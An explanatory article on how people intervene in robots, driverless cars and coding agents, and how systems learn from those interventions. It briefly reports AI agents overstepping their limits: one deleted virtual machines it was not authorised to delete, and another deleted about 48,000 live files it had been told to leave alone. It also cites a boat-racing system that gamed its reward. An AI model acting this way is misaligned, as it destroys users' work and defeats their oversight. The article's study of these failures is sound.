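# Human intervention in autonomous AI systems, and how systems learn common sense and values from it

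## What intervening in an autonomous system means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents that write and run code. The system's operator is the person who supervises it and may step in, such as an employee, a driver or an ordinary user. An intervention is any act by the operator that stops, blocks, replaces, changes or redirects what the system is doing or is about to do, such as hitting an emergency stop, grabbing a steering wheel or refusing a command on a screen.

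An intervention can also be evidence of how the system should behave. When someone steps in, the system was probably doing something wrong, and the way they step in gives a clue to what it should have done. Engineers can train the system on these clues so it behaves differently next time.

### A cup of coffee and a folder of files

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and a person pushes it aside because its path crosses an open laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways the arm could respond. Under impedance control, the usual method for arms that work close to people, the arm yields to the push like a spring and then returns to its planned path over the laptop, so the person has to keep pushing. The alternative is for the arm to treat the push as information about what the person wants and replan the rest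 of its movement. In simulation, an arm that did this kept clear of the laptop after four corrections. Ten people then corrected a real arm in three tasks, including the laptop one, and they pushed less hard and for less time when the arm learned. The sample was small, and the researchers showed participants which path to aim for, so the study is good evidence that an arm can learn a given goal from pushes, but weaker evidence about how people push when the goal is their own.

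The software counterpart is a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools that run commands on a computer. If a user asks the agent to tidy a project and it is about to delete files the user wants to keep, the user can refuse the command or tell the agent to move the files to an archive. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that a harmless-sounding request like "clean the folder" can hide a command that destroys data.

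OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised an agent to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it ran the cleanup on three other machines without asking, killing active processes and removing working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, but some unsaved work may already have been lost. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to a permissive reading of instructions, in which every action is allowed unless the user has clearly ruled it out, and says the behaviour occurs at low absolute rates.

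### Policies, rewards and two ways of learning

The policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The arm's policy takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs motor commands. The coding agent's policy takes in the user's request and the results of earlier commands and outputs the next command.

A reward function is a numerical score of behaviour. Losey and colleagues write the part that concerns the task as a weighted sum, θ · φ, where φ lists measurable features of the movement (its length, its height above the table, its closeness to the laptop) and θ gives their weights. Suppose the direct path is 1.0 metre long, with 0.3 metres of it above the laptop, and a detour that avoids the laptop is 1.2 metres long. The arm loses one point per metre travelled and a further *w* points per metre above the laptop, so the direct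 path scores −(1.0 + 0.3*w*) and the detour scores −1.2. A designer who never thought about laptops has in effect set *w* to zero, which makes the direct path score higher. The detour scores higher only if *w* is greater than two thirds. If the person cares about path length as much as the designer did, a push towards the detour is evidence that the person's *w* is above this threshold.

The value function estimates the reward still to come from a given situation. When the cup is ten centimetres from the laptop and moving towards it, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the value is already low. People step in based on a similar forecast, before the cup is over the keyboard. "Value" here means this estimate, not human values in the ordinary sense, which come up below.

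Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce people's actions. For example, engineers record people steering a robot arm around laptops, then train the network to match those recordings. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to discourage destructive commands. Its engineers had noticed that coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when they came across edits that a user had made in the meantime. During training, a simulated user therefore made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model was rewarded for leaving them alone.

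### Why the instructions leave things out

Engineers wrote that reward because they had already seen the problem, but nobody can write one for every problem in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people cannot write complete contracts, which would specify what to do in every possible circumstance. People fail to foresee some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the effort of drafting. They cannot put some things they care about into words that a court could apply, just as designers cannot express some goals in a form that known learning methods can use. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified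 rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". One of their examples is a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

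On this view, an intervention is part of the renegotiation. It happens when the unforeseen circumstance arises, and it comes from someone who can see the laptop.

Modern language models may not reliably fill these gaps by themselves, even though they have trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can state that coffee ruins computers. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, such as privacy limits or a risk of catastrophe, that the models could discover by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. That result dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

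However, general knowledge cannot supply everything that is missing. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each one in 32 ways, from fully explicit to vague, without changing the correct action. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", the figure fell to 8.6%. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared live system made almost no difference to how often the agents went ahead (64.0% of runs, against 65.5% without such hints). The models were small or are now old, and the researchers had switched off all confirmation, so these rates do not predict how current products would perform. But even a better model cannot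 deduce which of several old branches the user meant if nothing on the computer indicates it.

An agent could ask the user for the missing fact. In the same tests, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in roughly 40% of runs, and an agent running DeepSeek-v4 did so in under 2%. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of vague requests, found that agents seldom ask when the unclear part is a constraint, meaning what they may not touch. If the agent doesn't ask, the user can supply the missing fact only by intervening.

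### From one push to a new version

The arm in the coffee experiment adjusts its weights within seconds, while the cup is still in the air. Many systems learn from interventions more slowly, in a loop that runs through the people who build them:

1. The system acts, using its current policy.
2. The operator intervenes.
3. Software records what the system observed, what it was doing, what the operator did and what happened next.
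4. Engineers train a new version of the policy on the collected records.
5. They test the new version, including on situations that the old one handled well.
6. They redeploy, which means putting the new version to work, and the loop starts again.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, strictly separates acting from training. While a robot acts, new sensor readings can change its next movement without changing its policy. For example, an arm that swerves because its camera detects a laptop has not learned anything. Training changes the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network. New weights need validation before release, and releasing them does not yet put them in control of any particular robot. The person who pushed the arm on Monday may therefore have to push it again on Tuesday. But the delay gives engineers a chance to catch a bad lesson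 before it affects how an arm moves, which they would not have if the arm learned while moving.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system needs that person's approval before it acts. In software, this is usually an approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse an action. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. The terms are familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, where a human in the loop must order an attack before it happens and a human on the loop can abort it.

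A system that needs approval for every action is not autonomous in the sense given above, but products mix approval with autonomy. Ji and colleagues describe a range of settings in coding agents, from confirmation of each action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can decide when and how often it checks back with them, and that some choose fewer checks to save time. People who face many approval prompts also tend to start accepting them without much thought, a problem known as approval fatigue.

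A person on the loop can intervene only if they have time to react. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder held 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the links and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted, but that speed is normal for a computer, and few people could notice, understand and stop the deletion in that time. This makes the permissions a user grants beforehand more important. OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI engineer Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often with full access switched on and both the protective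 sandbox and automatic review switched off.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of such failures, describes how people generally issue fewer corrections as agents work for longer without input. Instead, people set limits before the agent starts or stop it after trouble has begun. This shift reduces safety and also gives systems less to learn from. A correction, as the term is used here, changes the system's behaviour and so shows a preferred alternative, which a stop alone does not do.

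### Errors, preferences and norms

Suppose the push came in time and the laptop stayed dry. The force sensors recorded a sideways push of a certain strength, which fits at least three explanations.

The arm may have made an error. Perhaps its camera missed the laptop, and the movement was bad even by the designer's own standard. Deleting the live files was also an error, because the developer had said to leave the originals alone, and an intervention would have repeated that instruction. Or the person may have a preference. Losey and colleagues use the cup to distinguish errors from preferences. An arm that tilts the cup until it spills is doing the task incorrectly, whereas an arm that carries it higher than this person likes is doing the task, but not the way they prefer. Or the arm may have broken a shared norm. In many offices it is bad manners to carry an open drink over a colleague's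 computer, even if nothing spills.

The explanation for an intervention determines how widely its lesson should apply. Engineers will want to fix a blind spot in every robot arm they have sold. A preference should apply only to the person who holds it, so that other users don't have to live with that person's taste. A norm applies across a community but may not apply outside it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that learning norms is a separate research problem from learning preferences, because a norm arises from how a group behaves and what it punishes, and can't be inferred from one person's choices.

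They also give a useful example of common sense, the everyday knowledge and expectations that people apply without stating them. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded on the same terms will knock the vase over. The worker knows that vases break and that people would blame whoever broke one. No fixed rule about vases would work, because nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical supplies for injured people, but they would if the vase were sacred to those people.

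Human values are what people consider important or acceptable beyond completing the task, such as privacy, fairness or respect for other people's property. Applying them to a particular case takes common sense. Someone who believes they should not destroy a colleague's work still needs common sense to recognize that an untidy folder with yesterday's date on it probably is that work. A preference may reflect a value or just a habit, and a single intervention will rarely show which.

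### Preventing harm and teaching the system

An operator who steps in may be trying to prevent harm now, to teach the system for later, or both, and the two aims can conflict. When a robot arm carries a cup too close to a laptop, the quickest shove that saves the laptop may also tilt the cup. Losey and colleagues found that people who meant to correct one thing about a movement often disturbed another, and an arm that learns from the whole push also learns the tilt. A slow, careful correction would teach better but might come too late. Similarly, killing an agent's process to save files leaves a record that something was wrong, but not of which files mattered or why.

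Waiting also lets the operator find out whether the system would have recovered by itself, and a company that pays people to supervise robots has reason to want fewer interventions. Gao and colleagues caution that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. How long an operator can wait depends on how reliable the system is in that situation, and on calibrated trust, meaning that the operator relies on the system only as far as its reliability warrants. If the damage would be permanent, the case for acting first is strong, because the operator can still add an explanation to the record afterwards.

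## Choosing how a person can step in

The designers' choice of controls limits what an operator can prevent and what the system can learn from the intervention. An operator with only a stop button cannot show a robot arm a better path around a laptop, and one who can only edit finished work cannot recover files that an agent has already erased.

### Seven forms of intervention

The times in this table are rough, and they count from the moment the person notices a problem or receives a request.

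| Form | What the person must see and do | Time it needs | If the person is wrong | What training can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | See that something is wrong; press a button or kill a process | About a second | The work halts for nothing, or halts somewhere dangerous | Something here was bad, but not what would be better |
| Refuse at an approval prompt | Understand the proposed action and its effects; accept or refuse | As long as the system can safely wait | A wrong yes lets harm through; a wrong no blocks useful work | Whether this action was acceptable in this situation |
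| Take over | Grasp the whole situation; perform the actions | Seconds to get oriented, then constant attention | The mistake becomes the system's action | A full sequence of actions, starting from trouble the system got into |
| Nudge or share control | Watch the movement; push or steer slightly | A second or so, while the system moves | The system's own command dilutes the mistake, or works against a good correction | The direction and size of the change the person wanted |
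| Give advice | Study what the system sends; answer its question or suggest a path | Seconds, during which the system must stay safe | Depends on whether the system can check the answer | The answer to a question that the system found hard |
| State a new instruction | Know what the goal should be; say, type or draw it | Seconds to minutes | The system pursues the wrong goal competently | How people's words and sketches relate to actions |
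| Undo or edit afterwards | Inspect the result; reverse or change it | Minutes to days, if the effect is reversible | Good work disappears or bad work stays | A pair: what the system made and what the person preferred |

Stopping a system takes the least effort from the operator, but its designers must prepare a safe way for it to stop. A robot arm can usually freeze in mid-air, but a truck should not halt in the fast lane of a freeway. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, that a truck that asks for help and gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

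An approval prompt gives people more time, though people with approval fatigue may not use it. May Mobility's reply to the senator describes a similar process for cars, in which agents can approve driving choices that the car proposes when these go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. A refusal teaches the system about that one proposal, but not what to do instead, unless the person can add a reason.

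In a takeover, the operator needs the skill to do the job and a fast connection to the machine. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and 4.7 metres at 35 miles per hour.

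A person can step in by giving a new instruction, which changes the goal and leaves the movements to the system. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for sidewalk robots, such as delivery robots. When the robot reaches a situation it cannot handle, the operator can type a short command, draw a rough path on the camera image, or draw an arrow for speed and direction. The robot still steers itself, and each instruction expires after a set time. Under similar conditions the system needed over 44% fewer takeovers, although Ma and colleagues also use "takeover" for this kind of guidance.

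To train the robot, the researchers needed instructions paired with the right movements. They started from recordings of people driving robots remotely, including 50 hours of their own, and had software generate an instruction to fit each stretch of driving. Records of one form of intervention (remote driving) can therefore teach a system to respond to another (instructions).

Undoing and editing let a person judge the actual result instead of a forecast. When a user rewrites three lines of an agent's code, the edit shows exactly what they preferred, but a user who changes nothing may have approved of the code or may not have read it. Designers can also make more mistakes reversible, for example by having an agent archive files for a week before deleting them.

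Most products need several forms of intervention. A coding agent might ask before running any command it cannot reverse, let the user undo ordinary edits, and stop whenever the user tells it to.

### Sharing control of a robot hand

The difference between taking over and sharing control is easy to see in a machine with many joints. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a robot with two arms and two human-like hands, capable of 56 independent movements in all. The operator wears finger-tracking gloves and presses a foot pedal to step in.

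Pressing the pedal can itself cause a failure. In ordinary remote control, the robot's hand copies the pose of the operator's hand. Suppose the robot is holding a bread clip with its thumb and finger 1 centimetre apart, while the operator's relaxed thumb and finger are 6 centimetres apart. At the handover, the commanded gap jumps from 1 to 6 centimetres and the robot drops the clip. Li and colleagues call this a gesture jump. It ruins the task, and the recorded data contains a person dropping the clip instead of a recovery.

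Their method copies how the operator's hand has moved since the handover, and ignores its pose:

robot fingertip now − robot fingertip at handover ≈ operator's fingertip now − operator's fingertip at handover

If the operator's hand stays still, the robot keeps its grip. If the operator widens the gap from 6 to 6.5 centimetres, the robot widens its own from 1 to about 1.5, ignoring differences in hand size. At each step the software searches for the joint angles that best fit this rule. It penalises sudden jumps and parts of the hand coming too close together, and it gives accurate pinching more weight as the operator's thumb and finger move together.

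The arms use a different blend:

target position = policy's target + *g* · *v* · Δ*t*

Here *v* is the velocity of the operator's wrist, measured over the last 0.04 seconds and smoothed, Δ*t* is the length of one control step, and *g* sets how strongly the wrist movement affects the arm. When the operator's wrist stops moving, *v* fades to zero and the arm follows the policy again. Unlike with a joystick, the operator does not have to return to a neutral position first.

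The system offers two modes, set by how heavily it weights the human input. In full takeover, the human commands dominate, which suits a serious failure. In copilot mode, the policy remains the main controller and the person adds small corrections.

Li and colleagues first tested the handover of control with a robot holding either a bread clip or an electric drill. Switching directly to ordinary remote control often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. The new method cut the average jump in the hand command by 99.8% with the clip and about 99% with the drill, and the robot kept a stable grasp in nearly all trials.

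They then measured how well people could work after the handover. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, operators using the new method took 42.8 seconds on average and retried one grasp. With ordinary remote control, they took 52.9 seconds and retried eight. Ordinary remote control was better for pressing the drill's trigger, succeeding ten times out of ten compared with eight for the new method, which does not line up the robot's fingers exactly with the operator's. Only two operators took part, so the times may partly reflect their habits.

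The last experiment tested what a policy could learn from the records. The starting policy had trained on 20 hours of people operating the robot remotely. The researchers trained further versions on those 20 hours plus one more hour of either remote operation, runs with full takeovers, or runs with copilot corrections. On three long tasks, such as unscrewing an assembly with the drill, the policies trained with intervention data beat those trained on remote operation alone by 19% on average. Copilot data generally gave the best results.

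Li and colleagues attribute this to where the data comes from. A skilled person's demonstration rarely includes the awkward positions that the policy gets into, whereas an intervention starts in one. A copilot correction also stays close to what the policy would have done, so the policy has less to change. Both modes used the new handover method, so smoother handovers cannot explain copilot's lead over takeover. That lead is tentative because each policy had only ten test runs. The researchers also warn that the recordings contain clumsy recoveries and panicked movements, which the policy learned to copy along with everything else.

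### Advice to a driverless car

Copilot mode needs an operator who watches continuously and reacts quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistance that needs neither. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. By September, the fleet had grown to over 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

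The agents respond to requests rather than watching particular cars. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, written the same month, describes the process. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the software matches it with a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent may report whether the car is clean, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to the pool. Meanwhile the car keeps driving or waiting autonomously. In most cases it resolves the question before anyone replies, and it can also reject the answer.

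About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay for messages between a car and a centre is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Such delays would matter a great deal for steering, but they matter much less when an agent answers a question from a stationary car, because reading the question takes far longer. Markey's office objects that nobody has established what delay is safe for remote advice, and that each company has in effect set its own limit.

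Waymo says it has never used remote driving. The closest tool it has built lets specially trained US staff prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, they had used it only in training. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb.

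A ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, does not show that the cars seldom need help. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 2,400 an hour. If an average answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents could give about five answers per ride. The real number may be far lower, and Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, but Markey's office found that all seven companies declined to disclose how often people help. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of the cars' safety record depends on the agents.

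### The school bus in Austin

The safety of this arrangement also depends on what a car does with a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case. Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

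Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither looks like a strong explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, while the staff Waymo doesn't require to have a US licence work abroad. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little because both the car and the bus were standing still. The agent may have misread the image or answered too quickly, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

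Waymo had already changed its software to keep cars from passing school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, traces an earlier fault to a software update in August 2025. Waymo cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles, but after the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly detected that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo changed the software to rank staying still for a bus with active signals above getting out of the way, and had installed the change in every affected car by 17 November.

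The January case came eight weeks later. The new ranking did not help, plausibly because it applies only when the car classifies the signals as active, and the agent's "No" changed that classification. If so, one mistaken answer could switch off the car's rule about school buses.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car illegally passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. The January case shows that human advice can cause a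 violation, but it is still unknown how many of these incidents involved a human answer, so we can't tell how often this happens.

### Human answers as evidence

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is credible for advice that the car can check against its own sensors. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. But a car often requests help identifying something when its own perception is uncertain. If the software then treats the answer as final, there is no further check to catch a mistake.

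A safer design combines the person's answer with the evidence the car already has. As an invented example, suppose the car estimates from its cameras a 95% probability that the bus has active signals, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off (98% against 2%), so the odds fall to 19 to 49. That still leaves a 28% chance that the signals are on and children are boarding. Even a very reliable person's answer can therefore leave too much doubt to act on.

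If a second agent also said "No", the chance would fall below 1%, provided the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if both were looking at the same blurred image.

A simple limit may be better than any calculation, because waiting for a bus takes a minute or so and hitting a child could be fatal. Under this limit, the car stays where it is while its own sensors detect flashing red lights or a stop arm, whatever a remote agent answers. The limit has to depend on something the answer cannot change. People should always be able to make the car more cautious, but they should need more than a bare "No" to make it less so.

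Fixed limits can also prevent people from correcting a machine's false alarms. A car that relied only on its own cameras could wait all morning behind a parked bus with faulty lights, or block an ambulance. Designers should therefore keep such limits few and use them where the cautious action does little harm. They can also provide a slower way to override them, such as requiring a senior agent to look at live video and record why the car may go. That record would be more useful for later training than the word "No", because engineers could check the reason against the video.

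As Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. Testing them separately would miss the Austin failure, in which a car that had correctly stopped set off again, relying on what a remote assistant told it.

Even a correct answer can go out of date. In November 2026 Waymo recalled software after a collision. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car in that collision followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and something then temporarily obstructed the officer. One protection is to make instructions expire, as the sidewalk robots' instructions do. A car could also check, just before it moves, that the scene still matches the one the person saw.

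## Deciding when control passes to a person

With Li and colleagues' two-armed robot, a person decides when to step in and does so with a foot pedal. Roboticists call this arrangement human-gated. Waymo's cars are robot-gated, which means the car decides when to call a person.

A person who decides when to take over has to watch all the time, but can catch mistakes that the system cannot detect. If the system decides, the person can do other work or look after many machines, but a system that is confidently wrong will not hand over control. Many products combine both approaches. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a usage study by Anthropic, Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. New users tend to approve each step, while experienced users let the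 agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

### What a question is worth

A system that decides when to call needs a rule for doing so. The simplest rule compares the loss that a question prevents with the cost of asking it:

ask when *p* × *L* × *c* > *K*

Here *p* is the chance that the planned action is an error, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *c* is the chance that the person catches it, and *K* is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose an agent is about to place an order with a supplier. There is a 2% chance that the order is wrong, a wrong order would lose 5,000 dollars, and the manager would catch half of the wrong ones. Asking the manager prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 50 dollars, which is far more than five minutes of the manager's time costs. If a wrong order would lose only 50 dollars, asking would prevent an expected loss of 50 cents, so the agent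 should place the order without asking.

The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and a company would have to measure its own. The rate also depends on how often the system asks. If approval fatigue leaves the manager catching only one wrong order in ten, a question that was worth 50 dollars is then worth only 10. A rule applied to each action separately doesn't account for this effect.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying a person, to the time an answer takes, and to each period that a task stays unfinished. In its model, several agents share one person who is only sometimes available, and each agent can search old records for a missing fact, work on other parts of its task, or ask. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. Which question the person should answer first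 depends on all the questions waiting, so no score computed for each agent separately gives the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct, but the Austin school bus case shows that answers can be wrong.

### Estimating the chance of error

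The chance of error can change from one second to the next, so a robot has to keep estimating it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an influential early method, computes two scores.

The first score, novelty, measures how much the movements proposed by several copies of the policy differ. Engineers train each copy on a different random sample of human demonstrations, so large differences probably mean that the demonstrations did not cover the robot's situation. The second score, risk, covers familiar situations that are still difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. A value function estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, with a discount for delay, and risk is one minus that estimate. The robot calls for help if either score is too high.

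The operator chooses how often the robot should call for a person, such as in 1% of time steps. For that rate, the software sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from situations the robot has already been in. The robot regains control only when its proposed movement is close to what the person is doing and the risk is below its median. If it regained control as soon as the scores fell below the original thresholds, control could switch back and forth whenever a score fluctuated around one of them.

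On a simulated ring-and-peg task, a robot trained this way succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person chose the moments to step in. Removing either score cut the successes to 49. But the method also used about 44 human actions per training episode, compared with 20 when a person chose, so part of its lead may come from more data.

Letting a system decide when to call a person helps only if it chooses the right times. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. When people had to watch all three and choose when to help, the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With the new method, in which the robots called for help, they completed 9.2, and people had time for a card-matching game between calls. An older robot-gated method called people 22 times on average, compared with 8 for the new one, and the robots completed only 3.0 tasks.

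A newer system, Tang and Zhi's *AutoIntervene* (2026), deals with policies that plan a short sequence of movements at a time. After a missed grasp, such a policy may carry on smoothly, folding a towel it isn't holding. The system works as follows:

1. Software builds a memory from successful runs, initially 30 demonstrations per task. Each entry pairs the views from three cameras with the 40 movement steps that came next.
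2. Five times a second, it looks for entries that resemble the current view in every camera. Among these, it picks the ones whose movements are closest to the policy's plan. One score measures how familiar the scene looks, and another how far the plan departs from what worked in similar scenes. The arm with the worse match determines the result.
3. Six more demonstrations, kept out of both training and memory, show what scores to expect when all goes well. A plan fails the check if its visual score would fall in the worst 5% of those scores, or if its movement score would.
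4. Two failed checks in a row pass control to the operator.
5. While the operator works, the policy keeps planning in the background, and the software checks those plans 30 times a second. The cut-offs are now stricter, at the worst 30% instead of the worst 5%. Two passes in a row return control to the policy.

While the policy is in control, the software searches only its memory of the current and later stages of the task, because a towel can look the same at two stages that need different movements. During a takeover, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have advanced the task.

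Tang and Zhi tested this on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. Average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of training on the recorded interventions. When an operator decided when to take over and hand back, success after the same training reached 68.6%, and the operator spent about 180 seconds per task instead of 123. Tang and Zhi think people tend to hand back late, which fills the recordings with movements the policy had already mastered. The operator's timing still gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks.

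In a separate test of the handover, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. The system called the operator in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal runs. These are good results, but a system that raised a false alarm in a quarter of normal runs would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in ten.

Neither method's scores can be used directly in the cost rule. A plan in the worst 5% is unusual, but the score alone doesn't show how often such plans fail. A budget of calls reflects how busy the operator is rather than how much harm a mistake would do, so with the same 1% budget, a robot pouring tea and a robot handling acid would ask for help equally often.

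### Thresholds for software agents

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action a software agent plans and choose whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Unless refusal is the most likely choice, the action goes ahead if the probability of executing makes up a large enough share of the combined probability of executing and asking. The company that deploys the model can set that threshold.

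Under the cost rule, the agent should ask a person when *q*, the chance that an action is fine, is below 1 − *K*/(*L* × *c*). Suppose an interruption costs 5 dollars (*K*) and the catch rate is 50% (*c*). The agent should then ask about an action that could lose 5,000 dollars (*L*) unless *q* is at least 99.8%, but for an action that could lose 100 dollars, 90% is enough. An agent that uses a single threshold for all actions will therefore ask too often about cheap mistakes or too rarely about expensive ones. The model's share also reflects how people and other models labelled its training examples, so engineers would have to check it against real outcomes before using it as *q*.

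Judging single actions is hard even for large models. The strongest general models that Chen and colleagues tested, from the first half of 2026, chose the right option in about 70% to 73% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 rarely asked unnecessarily, but it went ahead with more than 57% of the actions it should have asked about.

The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, has built a similar reviewer into its product. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. When it blocks an action, it first sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to do the job. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats, which is a low burden, but the figures do not measure how many harmful actions get through.

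### Learning from when people step in

Another approach is to learn when people step in of their own accord, and to ask at those moments. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected records for this purpose in a dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent, ten set by the researchers and ten of their own choice, such as finding a flight or drafting a post. The agent showed each action before taking it, and people could pause it or take over at any time. The 400 tasks contain 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. (The averages per task in the same paper would give only about 500 human steps, so the larger figure may include something else, such as pauses.)

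People stepped in for three reasons:

- **Errors.** The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck in a loop.
- **Preferences.** The agent ignored a stated limit such as a price, or the user had left something out. Some people realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
- **Help with difficult websites.** The agent could not cope with a menu or a captcha, or the user took over to prevent a mistake, especially one that would be hard to reverse.

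The researchers also measured how often each person stepped in, how much they did, how late in the task it happened and whether they gave control back. An algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups. Hands-off users almost never intervened. Hands-on users intervened often and sometimes handed control back. Collaborative users made short, early interventions and consistently returned control. Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves.

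Guo and colleagues trained two open models on 1,247 steps to predict interventions. For each step, the model received the history of the task, the current page and the agent's planned action, and output either "ask" or "continue". The researchers left out the hands-off users because those users provided no interventions to learn from. On 251 test steps, accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3% for the larger model, Gemma 27B, and from 18.3% to 81.7% for the smaller one.

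The scores are less impressive than they look, because people intervened in only about 15% of the test steps, so a program that never asked would also score 85.3%. The untrained Gemma did badly because it asked almost every time. After training, it caught 8 of the 37 real interventions (21.6%) and raised 8 false alarms. This is still more useful than never asking, but users would have to notice most problems themselves.

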